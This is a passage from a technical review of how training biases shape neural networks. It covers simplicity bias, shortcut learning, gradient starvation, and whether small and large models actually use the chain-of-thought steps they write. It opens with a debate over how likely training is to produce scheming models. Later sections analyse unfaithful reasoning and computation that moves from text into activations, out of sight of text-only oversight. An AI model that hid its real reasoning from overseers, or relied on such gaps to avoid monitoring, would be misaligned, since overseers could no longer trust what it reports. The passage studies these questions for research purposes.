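Carlsmith's reply concerns what to believe before anyone knows much about training's biases. If a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, and nobody knows what food Bob likes, it is reasonable to give substantial weight to the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Learning that Bob once chose golf, although the town had many more cinemas than golf courses, should not change that judgement much. Similarly, evidence that networks avoid overfitting counts against scheming only if the bias that prevents overfitting also disfavours schemers. A bias towards simplicity is an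 obvious candidate for what prevents overfitting, but some people argue that schemers can have simpler goals.

Belrose and Pope seem right that the number of functions is poor evidence about what training produces. But this point does not justify a probability of scheming as low as 0.1%, which would need evidence that training actively disfavours scheming. They briefly offer some, such as networks' tendency to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about training's biases could quickly outweigh the number of functions.

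### Simple in which language?

Whether a solution is simple can depend on the language used to describe it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example in arithmetic modulo 19. An unknown function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8, and 11 for 11. The obvious guess, $f(x)=x$, gives 0 for 0, but $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fits just as well and gives 9. The second function would have the shorter description in a language that gave it a one-letter name. More generally, one can present any preference among hypotheses as a preference for simplicity by giving the preferred ones short codes.

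Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap in recent explanations of why neural networks generalise. Classical statistics has a theorem that a learner restricted to a sufficiently limited class of models will probably do about as well on new data as on its training data. The limit is on the class's capacity to fit arbitrary data, so individual models in the class can be arbitrarily complicated. The newer explanations, including that of Mingard and colleagues, appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual models. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of good method.

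Solomonoff induction is an ambitious attempt to give a general principle for preferring simple hypotheses. It combines the predictions of all computer programs, giving shorter programs more weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that it justifies this preference and explains why no algorithm can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any algorithm that predicts sequences of 0s and 1s, one can build a sequence by calculating the algorithm's forecast at each step and then choosing a next digit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but the algorithm never learns to predict it.

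Ebtekar and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is not computable and that description length depends on the language. They treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal and replace absolute simplicity with accessibility, which is how short a program is for someone who can use all the information they already have. They prove that another predictor can beat this ideal only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. This justifies the choice of language more clearly, but it does not show which functions a particular network will learn.

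The dispute matters somewhat less for predicting which solution training selects than for explaining why that solution generalises. For a given architecture, each function has a definite volume however simplicity is defined, and researchers can estimate the larger volumes by sampling. The choice of description language matters again when they use simplicity to predict volumes they have not measured. Lempel-Ziv complexity, for example, depends on the order of the inputs. However, Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar correlations with several other complexity measures, which makes it less likely that their result is an artefact of one description language.

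### Would a simple mechanism be easy to inspect?

None of these measures of simplicity depends on whether a person can understand the computation. Grokking is the most hopeful case, because researchers have described the efficient circuit for modular addition as a trigonometric algorithm, while a memorising circuit has no comparably short rule.

Weight decay may also concentrate a computation in fewer neurons, which leaves an inspector fewer to examine. Sager and colleagues had spread modular addition over more neurons by equalising the neurons' learning signals. When they scaled weight decay by the same factors, the concentrated circuit returned, with 92 of the 256 neurons nearly unused. The concentration developed before the network grokked and changed little afterwards.

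But compression can also make a particular quantity harder to read. In the bracket-matching network in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, weight decay changed how the network represented nesting depth. The network still encoded depth, but in a nonlinear form that a linear readout could miss, so an overseer who relied on one might wrongly conclude that the network no longer tracked it.

A low learning coefficient $\lambda$ may not mean a short program either. *Simple versus Short* analyses programs whose code a machine may misread. Normally, a symbol that the program uses adds to $\lambda$, but it adds less if the program still gives the right answer when the machine misreads that symbol. Of two equally long and accurate programs, the posterior can therefore favour the one that corrects errors. Nobody knows whether neural network training has the same preference. If it does, a preference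 for low $\lambda$ would encourage the redundant routes that make necessity tests fail.

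## Shortcut learning: when the easier rule wins

Volume and description length are properties of whole solutions. Other researchers have studied the narrower question of which cue a network learns to use when an input contains several that predict the answer. Networks often use the cue that is easiest to learn, even when a harder one would be more reliable.

### Two meanings of "shortcut"

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the training data and on an ordinary held-out test, but fails on data from a different distribution where the intended rule would still work. In the paper's example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and moons are always in the other two corners. A rule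 could use shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape.

Researchers do not all define the term this way, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) counts a cue as spurious only if it carries information about the answer that the intended cue lacks, and does so in training but not in deployment. Using such a cue can lower the training loss. Location in the star and moon pictures would not qualify, because shape already determines the label. Geirhos and colleagues' definition covers both cases, but the shortcut and the intended rule have equal training loss only in the star and moon case.

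"Shortcut" also has a different meaning. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a network that computes a sequential process in far fewer layers than the process has steps. The paper treats such solutions as valid. This kind of shortcut may give the right answer on every input, unlike reliance on a spurious cue, which can fail in new situations. But an overseer who looks inside the network for the usual intermediate steps may not find them.

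### Extreme simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they knew exactly how simple each cue was. In one, every example had 50 coordinates. A single threshold on the first coordinate separated the two classes. Each of the other 49 also separated them perfectly, but required four thresholds because the classes alternated in five bands.

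After training, the researchers shuffled coordinates between examples. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex ones did not change their predictions and left their confidence essentially the same. The networks could learn the complex coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked on top of a photo of a car or truck. One of the networks could classify the photos alone with 95.4% accuracy, but every network trained on the combined images relied only on the digits.

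In these datasets the simple cue was at least as good as the others. Shah and colleagues then weakened the simple cue so that it predicted the label 95% of the time, while each complex coordinate still predicted the label perfectly. The networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on the test. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had presumably memorised most of the exceptions. Training did not find an available rule that fitted the training data at least as well and generalised better.

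Such datasets provide limited evidence about natural data, where the gap between easy and hard cues may be less stark. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers use partly artificial data because they have no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

### Gradient starvation

One explanation for this bias is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the idea for cross-entropy loss, which with two classes is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-u})$ from earlier. Each example's gradient contains the factor $1/(1+e^{u})$, which shrinks as $u$ grows and the model becomes confidently correct. Suppose every example contains an easy cue and a hard one:

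1. At the start $u$ is near 0, so the factor is about 0.5 and training strengthens the weights on both cues.
2. The weights on the easy cue grow faster, which raises $u$ on every example.
3. When $u$ reaches 5, the factor is about 0.0067. The hard cue's weights depend on the same examples, so their updates are now about 75 times smaller than they would have been at the start.
4. The loss is close to zero, and the network may stay largely insensitive to the hard cue however long training continues.

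Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this for networks in the lazy regime, with weight decay and two features that overlap slightly in the training examples. If $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0$$

Making the strong feature stronger therefore leaves the network less responsive to the weak one.

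Their best-known experiment used coloured digits. The network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% in the test. This result alone is weak evidence for gradient starvation, because colour was the better cue in training and any procedure that minimised the loss would have used it.

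As a remedy, the researchers penalised large outputs, which limits how much $u$ grows from one cue. Test accuracy on the coloured digits rose to 68.4%, although training accuracy fell to 70.0%. They tuned this penalty using the test environment, so a developer who did not know what would change in deployment should expect a smaller gain. In a second experiment, networks classified hair colour in photos of celebrities. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images, and networks trained the ordinary way classified only 40% of blond men correctly. A variant of the penalty raised this to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

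Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the easy cue still works on new data, a network that ignores weaker cues is less likely to overfit.

### Predictive cues and easy cues

A network might prefer a cue because it predicts the label well or because it is easy to extract from the input. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared these two influences using inputs of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy cue, which a linear rule could read, and the other half carried a hard cue, which required XOR. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the network preferred the easy cue even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

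In a separate experiment, researchers trained networks on images in which two of three features (colour, shape and texture) predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Colour was also the easiest of the three to read from an *untrained* network and texture the hardest, so part of the preference seems to exist before training starts.

Hermann and Lampinen also checked which of the two binary cues they could recover from the trained network's activations. They could recover the easy cue fairly well even when it did not predict the label, but could recover the hard cue reliably only when the network used it. Finding an easy concept in a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

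In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two properties independently and called them predictivity and availability. They generated two cues and made one more available by multiplying it by a larger number before mixing both into 100 inputs. They then compared how much each network relied on that cue with how much the statistically best classifier would. The comparison is necessary because using a partly informative cue is not in itself a mistake.

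When both cues were 90% predictive, networks relied too heavily on the more available one. They still did so when that cue was only 85% predictive but had 64 times the scale, and deeper networks showed more of this bias. Linear models were relatively unbiased because the cues disagreed often enough across the 3,200 training examples for the data to determine how much weight each cue should get. In the earlier linear example, the feature with three times the scale contributed 90% of the output because the model had only one training example, on which the cues agreed.

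More data can also help nonlinear networks. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers and simpler networks on data with two cues. Each cue was the parity of a hidden subset of bits (whether an odd number of them are 1), which is harder to learn when the subset has more bits. One cue had 8 bits and was 85% predictive, and Paren varied the number of bits and predictivity of the other. With at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network learned to use the more predictive cue in every case.

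This is fairly good evidence against the idea that networks always rely on the simplest cue, but the two results may be compatible. Shah and colleagues' networks could memorise the examples for which the simple cue was wrong, which left little gradient for learning a better rule. Memorising exceptions is harder in a larger dataset. Paren also found that networks trained on only 8,000 examples, with five weak cues and one perfect one, reached about 99.9% training accuracy but usually failed to use the perfect cue if it had ten or more bits. The transformer failed to learn the hardest versions even with unlimited fresh data.

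### Many sequential steps in a few layers

Liu and colleagues studied automata, which are processes with a finite number of states that read one input at a time. The next state depends only on the current state and the next input:

$$q_t=\delta(q_{t-1},\sigma_t)$$

A simple example is a light switch, where each input either toggles the light or leaves it alone. The obvious way to find the state after 100 inputs is to update it 100 times. A transformer with only a few layers has too few sequential steps to do this.

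The network can instead combine the inputs in pairs. "Toggle, then toggle" has the same effect as "leave alone", so two inputs reduce to one. Repeating this takes 100 inputs to 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1, which is seven rounds instead of 100 updates. The method works for every finite automaton, because each input acts as a function from states to states and the network can compose those functions before it knows the starting state. The number of layers the network needs grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

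Some automata need even fewer layers. For the light switch, attention can count all the toggles at once, and the rest of the layer can check whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that a large class of automata have solutions whose depth does not grow with sequence length. Others, such as the automaton that tracks arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, have no such solution unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

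These proofs show only that compressed solutions exist. To test whether training finds them, the researchers trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton. Training was unstable, so this is evidence that gradient descent can find such solutions, but not that it does so reliably.

The solutions broke down on unusual inputs. On the light-switch task, accuracy dropped when toggles were more or less common than in training, and when sequences were longer. This is probably because the network counts toggles and has to learn from examples which counts are odd. If half the inputs are toggles, only about one training sequence in a thousand has more than 65 of them. Recurrent networks, which update a state one input at a time, stayed perfectly accurate. A compressed algorithm that a network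 has only partly learned can therefore also be a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. The running count also replaces the quantity an overseer might look for, the current state of the light.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) showed in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* that how the data is presented can determine whether a network computes intermediate values. They trained a 12-layer transformer on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23, such as "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", and had it give the final value without writing out the steps. When the equations always came in order, the network correctly answered every test problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, though it had never trained on problems that long. Activation patching indicated that it computed each variable in turn and used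 the result in the next step.

When the researchers shuffled the equations, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%. The network seemed to chain the numbers directly, as in 6+2−3+4=9. This method fails if the second equation is b=3−a, because the minus sign applies to the whole value of a. On five-step problems with the equations in order, this network scored 92% when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did.

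The two networks trained on different data, so they are not loss-equivalent. On the shuffled data, stepwise computation would have had a lower loss than the chaining rule, because about a quarter of the steps subtracted a variable. Training still produced the chaining rule, which was easier. Stepwise computation is harder on shuffled equations because the network first has to find the variable each step uses. When the equations are in order, that variable is always the one it has just computed.

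### When a written step is the easier route

In error-free training data, the prompt and the written step predict the answer equally well, so which one a model learns to use may depend on which is easier. If the prompt is 2×9−19 and the written step is 18−19, a model that uses the step only has to subtract, while one that uses the prompt has to multiply first. Training should then favour using the step, and more strongly in longer problems, because the prompt requires more operations while the last written step still leaves only one.

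Liu and colleagues' results support this. They trained transformers to write down each state before computing the next, which made each update simple, and biased attention toward recent positions, which made the rest of the prompt less available. These models kept perfect accuracy on unusual and longer light-switch sequences.

But sometimes the prompt allows a shortcut. If a model is asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, it can link the tower directly to Paris without first identifying the country as France. It can also skip intermediate steps when the prompt contains a hint that gives away the answer.

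Gradient starvation could then lead a model to write good steps but ignore them. Training improves the written steps whether or not the model uses them. But if the model already assigns probability 0.99 to the right answer from the prompt alone, little gradient is left to teach it to read the answer from the working. The reverse can also happen, because a model that first learns to use the steps gets little gradient towards skipping them. Which route the model learns first may therefore matter a good deal, and a pretrained model begins fine-tuning with many direct routes from prompt to answer already in place. This is an extrapolation from experiments on other cues, and Wang and colleagues' arithmetic models provide a more direct test.

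### Have large models outgrown shortcuts?

Most of these networks were small and trained from scratch on narrow tasks. Large pretrained models see far more varied data, and a cue that works in one dataset should often fail in another. Paren's results with larger datasets fit this argument. There is also some evidence from language models. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), describes a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which pretrained models guessed from surface plausibility when the context contained distractors. After fine-tuning, the models looked up the intermediate items in sequence instead.

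Lin and colleagues gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with about 70 billion parameters, and told them to answer directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without such subtractions, so the number of steps was not the main difficulty. Pan and colleagues also describe work by Yang and colleagues on questions that need an intermediate fact. Models' accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed questions that models could answer through a direct association.

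Larger datasets do not necessarily remove the cues either. *UNMASK* (2026) cites a finding that systematic biases among the people who label data strengthen spurious correlations as datasets grow. Better scores after fine-tuning can also come from either reasoning or a shortcut. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes large gains from training on synthetic causal problems, and notes that one study reporting such gains did not check which of the two produced them.

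Lin and colleagues tested models from 2024. Current models can solve much harder problems without writing any reasoning, so they may well handle three-step arithmetic. That would show that they no longer use this particular faulty rule, but not that they compute the intermediate values one at a time, because a deeper or better-trained network could also have learned a correct compressed algorithm.

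## Small models trained to write their steps

Wang and colleagues used their modulo-97 problems to test whether training favours using the written step when that is the easier way to reach the answer. In one problem, the prompt 2×9−19 is followed by the step 18−19 and then the answer 96.

### Which route wins when the steps contain no errors

They trained three-layer transformers from scratch on 2,000,000 such examples. The first operator in each prompt was multiplication, and the second was addition or subtraction. After 62,500 training steps, they tested whether editing the written step changed the answer.

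The edit almost always changed the top answer. The INR, the share of problems on which the top answer stays the same, was 0. The IDS was 24.7, so after the edit a typical model gave its original answer a probability of roughly 2 in 100 billion. Training had produced the stepwise mechanism, one of the two with equal loss.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since the step contains one operator and the prompt contains two. The difference seems large, because there are 18,818 possible steps and about 1.8 million possible prompts. In the training data, a network sees each step about 106 times and each prompt about once.

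The result could instead have come from position, since the step is closer to the answer than the prompt is. To check, the researchers swapped the two, so that 18−19 came first, then 2×9−19, then the answer. The INR stayed at 0 and the IDS was 26.0, so the model still relied on the simpler expression.

They also trained models on harder prompts of the form $(a+b)\times c-d$, still with only one written step, so that using the step saves the model two operations instead of one. These models kept using the step at error rates where the original models had stopped using it. This is what we would expect from a preference for simplicity, but the harder task used a modulus of 29, so if the easier one used 97, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra operator.

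### When the steps contain errors

In most of the experiments, Wang and colleagues added errors to the training data. With probability $\varepsilon_1$, they replaced one of the two factors in the prompt with a random number, and with probability $\varepsilon_2$, they did the same to the first number in the step. They always kept the original problem's correct answer, so a training example might read 2×9−19, then 30−19, then 96. A model that calculates its answer from the step gets this example wrong.

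The two routes are then no longer loss-equivalent. Suppose 1% of prompts and 10% of steps contain errors. The lowest loss on the answer that each strategy can reach follows from these rates:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the step | 90% | 0.77 |
| Trust the answer if prompt and step agree, otherwise treat all 97 numbers as equally likely | 89% | 0.49 |
| Use only the prompt | 99% | 0.10 |
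| Use both, weighted by how reliable each is | 99% | 0.04 |

At these error rates, the model went through the first three strategies roughly in this order. It learned the format within 1,000 training steps and then worked from the written step, with about 90% accuracy. It then entered a mixed phase, in which it spread its probability almost evenly whenever the prompt and the written step disagreed. During this phase, accuracy stayed flat and the model became less certain on average, but the loss kept falling, as expected from the table. The model finally switched to working from the prompt and reached about 99% accuracy.

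The model probably still read the step to some extent in the last phase, which Wang and colleagues call skip-step reasoning. They report that its predictions converged to the best possible ones, which use both the prompt and the step. When the two conflict, the best prediction gives about 91% probability to the prompt's answer and 8% to the step's. This counts as ignoring the step under the INR because the top answer never changes, even though a wrong step still lowers the model's confidence.

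During the mixed phase, the network's internal activations also differed more between consistent and conflicting examples. Wang and colleagues call this implicit self-verification. It is evidence that the network detects a mismatch, but not that it checks its own work in the usual sense, because at that stage it does nothing to determine which source is wrong.

### Separating the bias from the loss

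To find out how many errors a model tolerates, the researchers trained models at four levels of prompt noise, from 1% to 50%, and many levels of step noise. At each level of prompt noise, the INR stayed near zero until step noise passed a threshold, then rose sharply. The threshold was higher than the prompt noise, so models kept using steps that were somewhat less reliable than the prompt. In the blog post *emergent reasoning*, Zhong (2026), a co-author of the paper, describes step noise at which this still happens as "slightly larger" than prompt noise.

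Only some of these results are evidence of an inductive bias. If the steps have fewer errors than the prompts, using the step has a lower loss than using the prompt, which is enough to explain why the model does it. If neither has errors, both routes have the same loss, and the bias determines which one the model uses. When the step noise is in the narrow range between the prompt noise and the threshold, using the prompt has a lower loss, but the model still uses the step, apparently because of the bias.

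That last effect may be only a delay. Wherever the step was noisier than the prompt, longer training generally moved models towards skipping it. The bias can permanently decide between computations of equal loss, but even a fairly small difference in loss seems to override it eventually. All the models in the threshold experiment trained for the same number of training steps, so the threshold partly reflects when training stopped, and a much longer run might have put it closer to the prompt noise.

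How long a model uses the step probably depends on how easily it can solve the whole problem directly, rather than on the number of layers itself. A five-layer model at the same noise levels used the step only briefly, and its INR was back at 1 between 5,000 and 10,000 training steps. When the researchers made the task larger, with a modulus of 113, the slower sequence of phases returned.

Near the boundary, the outcome also depended partly on the random seed. With 10% prompt noise, three seeds gave noticeably different timings and sometimes a different final phase. When prompts and steps both had 10% noise, the model stayed in the mixed phase. The best response to a conflict in that case is to split the probability between the two candidate answers rather than spread it over all 97 numbers. Wang and colleagues suspect that training was stuck at a local minimum or a saddle point.

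Another experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers trained models on problems of the form $(a\pm b)\times c$ with a modulus of 38, and tested them separately on problems where $c$ was 0, 2 or 19, which they call shortcuts because the prompt reveals much about the answer. They conclude that shortcuts encourage skipping. They report a lower INR on these problems, which by their own definition would mean the model used the step more. Their other two measures suggest it used the step less, so "lower" is probably a slip.

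Even a higher INR would be weak evidence of skipping here, because the two test sets could differ in INR without any skipping. If $c$ is 0, the answer is 0 whatever value the step contains, so a perfectly stepwise model would also keep its answer after an edit. Over the three values of $c$, such a model would have an INR of about 0.52, compared with about 0.08 on ordinary problems.

### An experiment with the opposite order

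Wang and colleagues' models used the step early and dropped it later. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) report nearly the reverse. They trained 12-layer transformers on a made-up database of 1,000 entities, with tasks such as finding the tallest of three people. The model had to write the three heights before naming the person. The training data included every individual fact but worked problems for only 90% of the entities. The test used the other 10%.

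Pengmei and colleagues measured unfaithfulness as the share of problems where the model's answer was correct but its trace was not. This share was near zero at first, grew during training and then fell back to near zero. It grew larger, and fell back later, when there were more items to compare or sort. They interpret this as a temporary phase in which the model finds shortcuts to the answer before it learns to follow its own trace.

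The difference in noise explains much of the apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues' result. Pengmei and colleagues' traces contained no errors, so nothing in training pushed the model to stop using them. Wang and colleagues' models also ended up using the step when the data were clean. The remaining disagreement is about the early phase, where the two groups measured different things.

A correct answer after an incorrect trace does not show that the model ignored the trace. Suppose the true heights are 65, 72 and 68, and the model writes 65, 72 and 66. A model that relies entirely on these numbers will still correctly name the second person as the tallest. This cannot happen in modular subtraction, because any change to the first number changes the result. A model that has learned only to name one of the three people will also be right a third of the time, whatever it writes. For sorting,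 the researchers gave partial credit for answers but not for whole sequences, which by itself makes answers score higher than whole sequences.

Some of the early gap may still come from shortcuts. But the models' traces became accurate faster than their answers did, which fits equally well with a model that learns to write the trace before it learns to use it. Testing on unfamiliar entities could also contribute to the gap, because facts about them are hard to recall and early traces will often be slightly wrong. Editing the traces at several points in training would distinguish these explanations.

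The closing gap has the same weakness as evidence, since a skip-step model that wrote perfect traces would also have no gap. Pengmei and colleagues did look inside the finished models, by disrupting individual activations. On comparison and sorting, no single token in the trace stood out as critical to the answer, perhaps because several values contribute. On a task that chains two facts together, such as finding the city where someone's employer is based, the answer clearly depended on a sequence of tokens. When this task involved unfamiliar entities, models trained without traces scored 0% and models trained with them scored 100%, so the models apparently never learned the direct route.

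Models that reason in their internal states instead of in text can also change how they use steps during training. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that supervising individual steps made these models more responsive to the relevant information late in training. A single test of a finished model can miss such changes.

### Rewarding only the final answer

In all of these experiments, the designers supplied the steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that chooses its own steps while reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer. In the task, called chain identification, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains of $n$ points each, in any order, followed by a starting point. The model writes one point after another until it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1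 if that point is the end of the chain containing the starting point, and 0 otherwise.

Their first theorem is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot always give the answer in one step. A network that could do so would also be able to track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, which, as in the earlier work on automata, would contradict a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. For any given depth, the one-step reward stays at least a fixed amount below 1 for some chain length and some mix of starting points. The same holds for any fixed number of written steps. The theorem does not rule out one-step answers on short chains, and a deeper network may be able to handle longer ones.

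With unlimited steps, a single layer is enough, and several procedures earn almost the full reward. The efficient one follows the links forward from the starting point. Another moves backward most of the time, forward occasionally, and almost never to the other chain. It eventually reaches the correct end, but the walk can be arbitrarily long. The reward depends only on the last point, so the two procedures earn nearly the same amount.

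Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training finds the efficient procedure if a constant share of the training problems are easy, meaning that they start within a fixed distance of the end of the chain. The training time needed grows as $n^2$, and the model then solves problems of any difficulty. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes from the start of training for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

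The reason is that an untrained model often jumps to the wrong place, and after that it is equally likely to finish at either end. Suppose it has a 10% chance of such a jump at each step. If it is one step from the end, it avoids a jump 90% of the time, so small improvements in how it moves visibly affect the reward. On a 50-step walk, it gets through without a jump only 0.5% of the time. The reward is then close to 50% however the model moves, so training has almost nothing to reinforce.

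The same argument suggests that the two procedures do not earn exactly the same reward. As long as the model sometimes jumps by mistake, a longer walk gives it more chances to do so, so the efficient procedure earns slightly more. The proof also assumes that the model starts out somewhat more likely to move forward than backward. The preference for efficiency therefore comes partly from the reward and partly from the model's initial tendencies, and Ran-Milo and colleagues use the term "implicit bias" for both. Their proof further assumes a one-layer network without the usual softmax, in which only the attention weights are trained, but the main results also held in experiments without most of these simplifications.

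They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model with 3 billion parameters, to solve systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. Models trained only on the hardest problems solved 52.9% of hard test problems. Those trained on problems of all difficulties solved 96.2%, and those trained without the hardest third still solved 91.6%. In a simpler version of the task, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as following the efficient procedure step by step.

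These results concern a different choice from the one in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Following the chain and wandering along it are both visible procedures, and in the model that the theory covers, each new point depends on the points just written. The theorems establish which visible procedure training selects, but not whether it would select a visible procedure over a hidden one. On long chains, the first theorem rules out a hidden procedure. The Qwen models might have had one available, and nobody edited the written solutions to see whether the answers depended on them, so the 98% figure describes only what the models wrote.

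### Moving the steps inside the network

Training on written steps may enable a network to learn an internal computation that it cannot learn from answers alone. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove this for parity in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at $k$ secret positions. When $k$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, gradient-based training on answers alone cannot teach a network this task from a reasonable amount of data, even though suitable weights exist. The task is easy to learn when the intermediate products are written out.

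Their method first provides the steps and then removes them. For $k=16$, the calculation forms a tree, with eight products of two numbers, then four products of those, then two, then the answer. In the first stage of training, the model receives all of these products. Each later stage blanks one more level of the tree, until in the last stage the model receives none and has to give the answer directly. This takes $\log_2 k$ stages, here four. Huang and colleagues prove that a network with one layer per level then solves the problem almost perfectly. An earlier method removed the steps one at a time, which takes many more stages.

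In an experiment with 30 inputs and 16 secret positions, a four-layer network reached 100% accuracy. The loss jumped each time a level disappeared from the text, then quickly fell again. At the end, each layer attended to the two numbers it had to multiply at its level of the tree. The intermediate products had therefore moved from the text into the activations, where someone with access to the network could still find them, but someone reading only the text could not.

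The proof depends on substantial help from the designers, who fixed in advance which layer computes which level, restricted what each position could attend to, and rounded the weights after every update. It shows that internalization is possible in principle, but it is much weaker evidence about what an ordinary transformer would do.

It does not contradict the theorem on chain identification either, because Huang and colleagues let the number of layers grow with the problem. Nor is training breaking a tie here, since removing the steps leaves only the hidden route. But practice at writing steps might, by the same mechanism, make a model better at working without them. The written and hidden routes could then tie on problems where only one was available at first.

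Researchers have begun to apply the idea to language models. In *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026), a frozen teacher model receives the problem and the first part of the reasoning, while the student receives only the problem. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the text that follows, so it has to encode the missing reasoning in its parameters.

### Learning the wrong rule for each step

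A model that uses its written steps may still have learned the wrong rule for getting from one step to the next. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analyse this mathematically in a model that learns to fit a linear rule to data by gradient descent. Each training trace is a series of estimates, and the model learns to predict the next estimate from the current one and the data.

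Whether it learns the correct update depends on two quantities. One, $\alpha$, is the number of data points in each problem, relative to the number of unknowns. The other, $\varphi$, is roughly the total number of demonstrated steps across all training problems, also relative to the number of unknowns. For very large problems, the model recovers gradient descent exactly if

$$\varphi>\max\{1,\,1/\alpha\}$$

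and it can then continue correctly for more steps than any training trace contained. Problems with few data points need more demonstrations. At $\alpha=0.625$, for example, $\varphi$ has to exceed 1.6 instead of 1.

Takanami and Pehlevan explain this with an analogy. If every example of sorting uses a list without repeated numbers, the examples fit both sorting and removing duplicates before sorting. Short problems likewise fit several update rules. This is another case of underspecification, here in a procedure whose steps the model writes out.

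When $\alpha$ is below 1, adding demonstrations can at first increase the model's error. With very few demonstrations, the model adds almost the same correction at every step, and its squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. With more, it begins to use its current estimate, but incorrectly, and the error grows exponentially. With still more, the error stays bounded, and finally the model learns the right rule. Transformers with ordinary softmax attention showed a similar decline and recovery. Takanami and Pehlevan note that Ren and colleagues saw real language models' performance fall and then recover during fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, though that resemblance could have other causes.

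The theory cannot show whether a model would skip its steps, because the design does not allow skipping. The network always carries the current estimate to the next step and never has to produce a separate final answer that it could work out directly from the data.

### How much of this applies to large models

The arithmetic experiments are good evidence that training can favour a written step even when it gives no loss advantage, but much weaker evidence that this will happen in a large language model. Zhong suggests that reasoning data with few errors may turn "pattern-matching models into causal reasoners", but says he has not tested this hypothesis outside the synthetic task. Wang and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, and their models started from random weights, so they lacked the ways of computing an answer directly that a pretrained model already has.

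The result about noise may carry over better, because it depends mostly on the loss. Errors in real reasoning can have an effect similar to that of random numbers. For instance, if developers select training traces by checking only the final answers, they will keep some in which a wrong step comes before a right answer. Such traces reward a model for ignoring the step, as 30−19 followed by 96 did in the arithmetic task. More capable models would probably learn this sooner, as the five-layer network did, at least on problems they can solve directly.

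This suggests that a large model would rely on its written steps on tasks where they are more reliable than its direct answers, and increasingly ignore them on tasks where its direct answers are better, which are the tasks to worry about. If so, whether a model uses its reasoning depends on the task, and the same model could be stepwise on long calculations and skip-step on easy questions.

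## Whether large language models use the reasoning they write

If a model uses its written steps only where they are more reliable than its direct answers, tests on large models should give different results for easy and hard tasks. Three studies from 2026 provide some evidence on this, covering models from open ones with under a billion parameters to commercial systems such as GPT-5.4. Each study interfered with the reasoning in a different way, so their percentages are hard to compare directly.

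### Planting an error

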